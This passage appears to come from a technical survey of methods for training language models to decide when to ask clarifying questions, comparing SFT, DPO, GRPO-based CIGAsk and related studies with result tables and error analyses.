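Zhang and colleagues needed example clarifying questions for SFT before they trained on simulated outcomes. GPT-4 took a request and a set of possible answers and wrote a question to find out which answer the user wanted. In one dataset, the answers came from AmbigQA's human annotators. In the other, Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 20 answers per request from Llama2-7b and kept only requests for which at least one sample matched an annotated answer.

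They trained models that always ask on each dataset, followed by DPO on simulated outcomes. The scores are answer F1 on the AmbigQA test set:

| Possible answers from | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.9 | 34.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama2-7b | 28.3 | 36.4 | 32.9 |
| Both datasets combined | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Llama2's answers worked better than the human ones for all three models, even though the test uses human answers. The advantage was largest for Llama2 itself (2.4 points) and smallest for Gemma (0.6 points). This fits the idea that a useful question distinguishes between answers the model can give.

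This comparison is confounded, though, because the two datasets contain different requests, and the filter on the second one favors requests that Llama2 can answer correctly. The combined dataset is also twice as large, which may explain much of its advantage. Because these models ask a question every time, the experiment tests which questions to ask rather than when to ask.

A second experiment is closer to the choice between asking and answering. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama2 as a classifier that predicts whether a clarifying question is necessary. The model trained on simulated outcomes then wrote either a question or an answer, as the classifier directed. They compared this with letting the same model make its own choice:

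| Who decides | Share of requests with a question | Agreement with human ambiguity labels | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 54% | 59.0% | 23.9 |
| The model trained on outcomes | 56% | 53.7% | 24.3 |
| Random choice | 56% | 52.1% | 23.4 |

The classifier matched the human labels more often but led to slightly worse answers. The labels don't reflect what the model knows, so a clarifying question can be labeled as the right choice even when the model couldn't use the user's reply.

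The two methods' answers differ by only 0.4 points of F1, and neither method agrees well with the human labels. Since 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions are labeled ambiguous, calling every question ambiguous would give 59.8% agreement, more than the classifier achieved. Still, the experiment shows that better agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee better answers, at least for small models that answer from memory.

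### What random errors do to DPO

No source of labels is free of mistakes, and the DPO loss makes it possible to calculate what random ones do. Take a group of requests that the model can't tell apart, all of which call for a question. Let $m$ be the reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the question minus that of the answer. If labeling errors reverse a fraction $e$ of the pairs, a share $1-e$ still prefer the question. The average loss then has the same form as in the earlier calculation for unbalanced pairs, and it is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$. The best margin is therefore

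$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Reversed pairs | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 |

With no errors, the best margin is infinite, and training would push the two replies apart for as long as it ran. Even a few errors make the best margin finite, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking. At the best margin for 20% errors, each reversed pair has a weight of 0.8 and each correct pair has a weight of 0.2. The reversed pairs are a quarter as common but have four times the weight, so the two groups' effects on the margin cancel out.

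As long as fewer than half the pairs are reversed, the margin stays positive and the model moves toward the right action. Whether it moves far enough depends on $\beta$, since the change in the log-odds is $m/\beta$. In the example about materialism, the question started 15 units of log-probability behind the answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 20% errors, the best margin moves the question up by 13.9 units, which leaves the answer about three times as likely as the question. With $\beta = 0.01$, even 40% errors would allow a change of about 40 units. In theory, then, a small $\beta$ makes DPO more tolerant of random errors.

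The calculation assumes that the model can't memorize individual pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model that goes through a few hundred pairs 12 times may well memorize some, including the wrong ones. This may partly explain why macro F1 fell below its SFT level when Chen and colleagues chose actions at random, although the formula predicts no change when half the pairs are reversed.

An agreement statistic doesn't belong in this formula, because a kappa of 0.26 doesn't mean that 74% of the labels are wrong. With that kappa, two annotators disagree on about 15% of questions if they mark 11.5% as ambiguous, and on 37% if they mark half as ambiguous. If each annotator makes mistakes independently and at the same rate on both kinds of question, the error rate would be about 8% in the first case and 25% in the second. Even perfect agreement doesn't rule out errors, since both annotators may share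 a misconception.

Even a low error rate can make the rarer label unreliable. With an 8% error rate in the first case, about two thirds of the questions marked ambiguous would be clear, because clear questions are so much more common. DPO could still learn the right choice from plenty of data, since most of the labels on each kind of question would be correct, but 50 conversations would give it very few genuinely ambiguous questions to learn from.

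### Systematic errors

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they depend on something the model can recognize. Suppose 3% of a corpus's labels are wrong, all of them on requests that leave out the year. An annotator might label these requests as needing a clarifying question, although nearly every user means the latest year. Every pair in this group is then reversed, so $e = 1$ and the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain to ask. The other 97% of the labels don't correct this, because the model can tell their requests apart from the ones that leave out the year.

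If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, as they do in all three of ACT's corpora, the scores won't show which labels are wrong. Random errors lower a good model's macro F1 because no model can predict them, while systematic errors raise the macro F1 of a model that has learned them. Systematic errors could come from an annotation rule for PACIFIC, from Gemini's rewriting in AmbigSQL, or from a language model that labels too many requests as ambiguous. Training on outcomes avoids these errors but introduces others, such as those caused by simulated users who give hints.

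Labels from a different source can reveal a systematic error that more labels from the same source would repeat. A developer could have several people read each of a few hundred test requests, with its table or passage but without the assistant's reply, and write down what they think the user wants. If they all write the same thing, a clarifying question would probably annoy the user, whatever the original label. The developer could then compare the model's choices with these answers separately for each kind of request, such as those without a year or a sorting direction. A model that has learned a systematic error would do much worse on one kind than on the others.

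## Failures that remain after training, and when to use reinforcement learning instead

### A good question, then a wrong answer

A model that has learned when to ask can still answer wrongly once it has the missing detail. In the scores, this shows up as a high macro F1 next to a low score for answers that follow a clarifying question. Su and Healey measured the gap on PACIFIC. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT, and GPT-4o judged each final answer right or wrong:

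| | Asks on ambiguous turns | Right answers after asking | Right answers on clear turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.3% | 0% | 32% |
| Llama, SFT | 68% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen, SFT | 71% | 18% | 36% |

Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main bottleneck. The last column suggests a broader problem, because both models also get most of the clear turns wrong, even though nothing is missing from them. These models have trouble reading financial tables and calculating from them with or without a clarifying question. After clarification, Llama loses about 10 more points and Qwen about 18.

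Part of that further loss comes from bad questions. GPT-4o also played the user, and it gave the corpus's reply only if the model's question meant the same as the corpus's question. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant", and the model had to guess. The 28% and 18% therefore depend on both asking for the right detail and using it. Scoring both models after the same fixed question and reply would separate these skills, but the published test seems to have left out the turns needed to do this. Its rates are consistent with a test of 1,662 turns, the size of PACIFIC's development set without the 320 turns that follow a clarifying question.

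Su and Healey tried to fix this by having GPT-4o add exchanges to each training dialogue. Adding one exchange raised overall accuracy from 34% to 38% for Llama and from 31% to 34% for Qwen, while adding nine raised it only to 40% and 35%. Changing the model that wrote the added exchanges, or the share of clarifying questions in them, made little difference.

They also had GPT-4o add a sentence to each assistant turn explaining why the assistant had asked or answered. Llama's overall accuracy fell to 25% after training on these reasons. With GPT-4o's reasons in the prompt at test time, the same model chose correctly on 96% of ambiguous turns, since GPT-4o had seen the corpus reply and its reasons largely revealed whether to ask or answer. But only 13% of the answers after a clarifying question were right.

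These experiments use SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about preference methods. Their results are consistent with ACT's ablation, in which simulating the conversation added seven points to the post-clarification score. Pairs that contrast only first replies can't teach a model to use what the user says next, so a developer who sees this failure should train on whole conversations. If the model also scores badly on clear turns, a stronger base model will probably help more.

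### Questions and hedges on clear requests

Preference training can also make a model ask when nothing is unclear, which shows up in its rate of asking on clear requests.

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) studied pronouns that may refer to several things. In one example, a conversation mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Both the helicopter and the owl can fly, so "it" is ambiguous. If the conversation mentions only the helicopter and the drum, common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. The test has 227 ambiguous cases and 52 clear ones.

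After DPO training on 1,388 preference pairs in five languages, Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct replies on ambiguous cases rose from 13.5% to 96.5%. The rejected replies in the pairs were Llama's own mistakes, and the preferred ones came from other models.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring rule favors questions and hedges. A clarifying question always counts as correct, and a hedge ("If you mean the owl...") counts if it names at least one of the things mentioned. A plain answer has to cover both the helicopter and the owl. Before training, Llama gave plain answers 92% of the time. Afterwards, it asked a clarifying question in 60% of cases, hedged in 36% and gave a plain answer in 4%.

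On the clear cases, the number of correct replies stayed about the same, but in all five languages questions and hedges replaced many of the answers. The score doesn't reflect this change because it counts needless questions as correct.

Ellinger and Groh's training mix helps to explain the shift:

| Type of request | Preferred reply answers | Preferred reply hedges | Preferred reply asks |
|---|---|---|---|
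| Ambiguous reference | 674 | 411 | 264 |
| Clear reference | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Basic clarification case | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The 30 basic cases, in which the user's question is obviously ambiguous, are too few to have caused the change by themselves. The shortage of clear requests is more serious, with only nine pairs coming from them. But almost half of all the preferred replies are answers, so a lack of answers to imitate can't fully explain the change either.

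The rejected replies are the more likely cause. Under a rule that counts every clarifying question as correct, no pair can reject one, so nearly all the rejected replies must be answers. Training then lowers the probability of an answer in almost every pair, while about half the pairs raise the probability of a question or hedge. Including pairs that reject questions as well as pairs that reject answers is meant to prevent this imbalance.

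Ellinger and Groh call for more examples of clear requests to encourage direct answers. That may not be enough by itself. If the rejected replies still come from Llama's mistakes, each new pair on a clear request will contrast a right answer with a wrong one, not with a needless question. The developer also has to count needless questions as mistakes, so that some pairs reject them.

Such habits can spread well beyond the training examples. All the training pairs on ambiguous references concerned flying, but the trained model also asked clarifying questions and hedged about things that swim or taste sweet. When asked in French to define words with several meanings, it acknowledged more than one meaning 98% of the time, up from 15%. This transfer is useful, but a habit of asking needless questions could spread just as easily.

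### Results that change with the simulated user

If a different model plays the user and the scores move, they partly measure the simulator. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* tests this with one assistant, GPT-5.4, and two kinds of simulated user. One is a language model with ordinary instructions. The other may reveal only items from a fixed list of preferences, such as "seniority means age", and tells the assistant to use its best judgment when a question has nothing to do with the list. Either GPT-5 or Phi-4, a smaller model, plays each user:

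| | Ordinary user, GPT-5 | Ordinary user, Phi-4 | Restricted user, GPT-5 | Restricted user, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 63.2% | 45.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 1.98 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 3.02 |
| User gives too much away | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| User invents something | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary instructions, switching the simulated user from GPT-5 to Phi-4 lowered the same assistant's score by nearly 18 points. With the restricted user, the difference was half a point. The restricted user makes results easier to reproduce, but it isn't meant to behave like a real person, so it doesn't show how people would react.

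It also differs from the simulators used for ACT and double-turn preferences in a way that affects the value of asking. When the assistant answers on a wrong assumption, the user corrects it and the conversation goes on, for up to ten turns. The paper compares several instructions for GPT-5.4 under these conditions. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of turns:

| Instruction | AmbigQA | Ambrosia (database queries) | nvBench 2.0 (charts) |
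|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% (1.90) | 66.2% (1.84) | 69.5% (1.83) |
| Always clarify | 59.8% (4.20) | 61.7% (3.33) | 70.1% (2.30) |
| DisPO | 64.7% (2.10) | 68.7% (2.00) | 69.3% (2.05) |

DisPO (dissatisfaction-guided prompt optimization) changes the system prompt rather than the model's weights, and is unrelated to DPO despite the similar name. An automated reviewer went through 600 conversations, noted wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions, and refined the prompt to prevent them. The resulting eight rules include asking about all the ambiguities at once and never reopening a point the user has settled. On AmbigQA, the share of conversations with none of these faults rose from 32% to 39%, compared with 25% under an instruction to always clarify.

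In one study, always asking a clarifying question more than doubled the length of AmbigQA conversations and made the final answers slightly worse. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the same corpus, always asking raised answer F1 by about 12 points. The studies used different models and measures, and their conversations also followed different rules. Zhang and colleagues' simulation ends with the first answer, so a wrong guess is final. If the user can object, a wrong guess may add only one more turn.

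Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion with a method that estimates the benefit of a question before asking it. When users could easily correct an answer, the method often estimated that asking had no advantage over answering and waiting for the correction. Training on conversations that stop at the first answer may therefore make a search assistant ask too many questions. Such training suits an agent that sends payments or deletes files much better, because a correction may come too late.

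Every request in the DisPO comparison is ambiguous, and the DisPO prompt includes that information. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the prompt would make the model ask needless questions when requests are clear.

For a trained model, the practical check is to repeat the evaluation with a second simulator that uses a different model and different rules. If the two simulators rank two methods differently, neither ranking is safe to rely on without a test on people.

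### Rewards in place of pairs

A preference pair records which of two replies is better but not by how much. Reinforcement learning can instead use a numerical reward that penalizes a wrong answer more than a needless question.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, make this price explicit in a shopping task where the assistant has to work out which item the user means. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and each question costs 0.1. Suppose the assistant would be right with probability $g$ if it guessed and $a$ if it asked one question first. Asking pays when

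$$(2a - 1) - 0.1 > 2g - 1, \quad\text{or}\quad a - g > 0.05.$$

A developer who wants the model to ask fewer questions can raise the penalty for asking and train again. SFT has no such setting because it treats a needless question and a wrong answer as the same kind of departure from the example. Preference pairs built from ambiguity labels also lack this setting.

CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, applies reinforcement learning to PACIFIC. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same request. For each request, the policy holds five conversations with GPT-4o as the user, and each conversation earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates

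$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)},$$

raises the probability of what the policy wrote in conversations with a positive $A_i$, and lowers it in the others. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, as in the objective from which DPO derives.

At the end of a conversation, the reward is the F1 of the final answer plus a bonus or penalty of 0.3 that depends on the ambiguity label. The policy gains 0.3 if it asks on an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. For answers that are completely right or completely wrong, the totals are:

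| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, right | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers at once, wrong | −0.3 | 0 |
| Asks, then answers right | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks, then answers wrong | 0.3 | −0.3 |

On an ambiguous request, a lucky guess earns more than a question followed by a wrong answer. ACT would reject the guess either way.

Suppose five conversations about the Americas consist of two wrong guesses, one lucky guess, one question that leads to the right answer and one that doesn't. The mean reward is 0.34. The successful question gets an $A_i$ of about 1.6, the lucky guess 0.6, the unsuccessful question −0.1, and each wrong guess −1.0. A single update thus reinforces the successful question most, but it also reinforces the lucky guess.

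GRPO compares only conversations about the same request, so only the difference in reward between asking and not asking matters. That difference is 0.6 on ambiguous requests and 0.3 on clear ones, so the penalty for asking a needless question is half the penalty for failing to ask a needed one.

### Credit for useful questions

The bonus pays for any question on an ambiguous request, however useless. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate credit for each question. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice, once with the user's reply $u$ in the conversation $h$ and once with that reply removed:

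$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h).$$

If "Lease receivables" raised the probability of "$3,419" from 0.2 to 0.8 (invented figures), IG would be 1.39. CIGAsk would multiply this by 0.3, for a credit of 0.42 before normalization.

In an example from PACIFIC, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward without giving the year. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and answered correctly. The reply to the vague question added almost nothing, so such a question would get little or no credit.

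The copy of the policy that scores clarifying questions has to stay frozen. When the policy in training scored its own questions, final-answer F1 fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and it asked a clarifying question on only 23% of ambiguous requests.

Removing parts of the reward shows what each contributes for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC:

| Reward | Final-answer F1 | F1 after a question | Asks on ambiguous | Asks on clear |
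|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |
| No bonus for asking | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| No credit for useful questions | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |

Rewarding only right answers hardly taught the model to ask. It learned to ask mostly from the bonus, which requires an ambiguity label for every training request, so this kind of reinforcement learning has the same labeling problems as preference pairs. The paper suggests estimating ambiguity from sampled answers instead, but that signal doesn't distinguish ambiguity from the model's ignorance, which was also a problem for Yang and colleagues.

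CIGAsk also depends on the model that simulates the user. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed final-answer F1 (78.3), but with a 3-billion-parameter one it fell to 67.7. In a check of eight cases, the larger Qwen model's replies matched the simulated user's true intent every time, and the smaller one's matched only once. In one case, the smaller model answered a question about which expense the user meant with research and development instead of administrative costs. A wrong reply like this can make the credit for a good question negative.

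### Whether the reward beats the pairs

No experiment settles this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trains no DPO model of its own, but it does include a CIGAsk run on Zephyr, ACT's base model:

| | ACT, 250 conversations | CIGAsk on Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,923 | about 15,000 |
| Final-answer F1 | 65.7 | 70.9 |
| F1 after a question | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| Asks on ambiguous requests | 75% (estimate) | 71% |
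| Asks on clear requests | 1% (estimate) | 4% |

CIGAsk gives better answers than ACT, but it had nearly eight times as many examples, and the two evaluations use different simulated users and scoring. CIGAsk is no better at choosing between asking and answering. Its rates of asking on ambiguous and clear requests imply a macro F1 of about 84, compared with 89.6 for ACT. For the Qwen model with the best final answers, the rates imply only about 69, because it asks so many needless questions.

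The paper also presents reinforcement learning as necessary because its SFT model never asked a clarifying question, but that model had trained on only about 1,300 conversations. When Su and Healey trained the same Qwen model with SFT for longer, it asked on 71% of ambiguous turns and 1% of clear ones. SFT on enough dialogues from the task should therefore be the first baseline for either approach.

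CIGAsk's scores may also be unstable. Final-answer F1 was 73.6 with no bonus, 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1, 79.5 with 0.3 and 70.3 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should be worse than none. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of this pattern may be chance, and the chosen setting may look better than it is.

### Which approach to choose

With only a few hundred conversations, there is better evidence for preference pairs than for reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues tested ACT on 50 to 250 conversations. CIGAsk's results come from thousands of examples per corpus, and the paper doesn't report results with fewer.

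GRPO also depends on the starting model, because it can learn the value of asking only if some of the five conversations in a group contain a question and others don't. If the model asks 5% of the time, 23% of groups will include a question, but only 5% will if it asks 1% of the time. An ask-versus-answer pair always includes a question. A model that almost never asks should therefore learn to ask from SFT or pairs before any reinforcement learning. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also start all their reinforcement learning from an SFT model.

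**Quality of labels.** ACT and CIGAsk both need good ambiguity labels. If the labels are poor but the right answers are known, developers can use double-turn preferences or reward only the final answer, neither of which requires ambiguity labels. On PACIFIC, however, rewarding only the final answer led to very few questions. Penalizing each question, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy do, makes sense when the developer can say how many extra right answers would justify one more question.

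CIGAsk needs tasks with checkable answers, because it scores every final answer during training and uses the correct answer to assign credit for questions. It suits tasks whose answers are database queries or figures from a table. Automatic scores are much less trustworthy for advice or creative writing, but a person can still say which of two replies is better, so fixed preference pairs, without ACT's simulated conversations, are the safer choice for these tasks.

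CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter training run took about 22 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 176 GPU-hours, plus the calls to GPT-4o. ACT's longest run took 128 GPU-hours on older A100s. The gap is modest because both methods generate new text throughout training. DPO on fixed pairs skips this generation, so it suits a small compute budget better than either method, though its final answers are somewhat worse.

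Some developers can avoid training the whole model. Khebour and Krishnaswamy keep an SFT model frozen and use reinforcement learning to train only a small component. At each turn, the SFT model writes one question and one answer, and the component picks between them. This method asked the right number of questions more consistently than GRPO did.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method requires no training. It uses a language model to list what the user might want, simulates the replies to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The simulation runs again at every turn, so the method suits tasks where mistakes have serious consequences better than a busy service that answers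 short questions.
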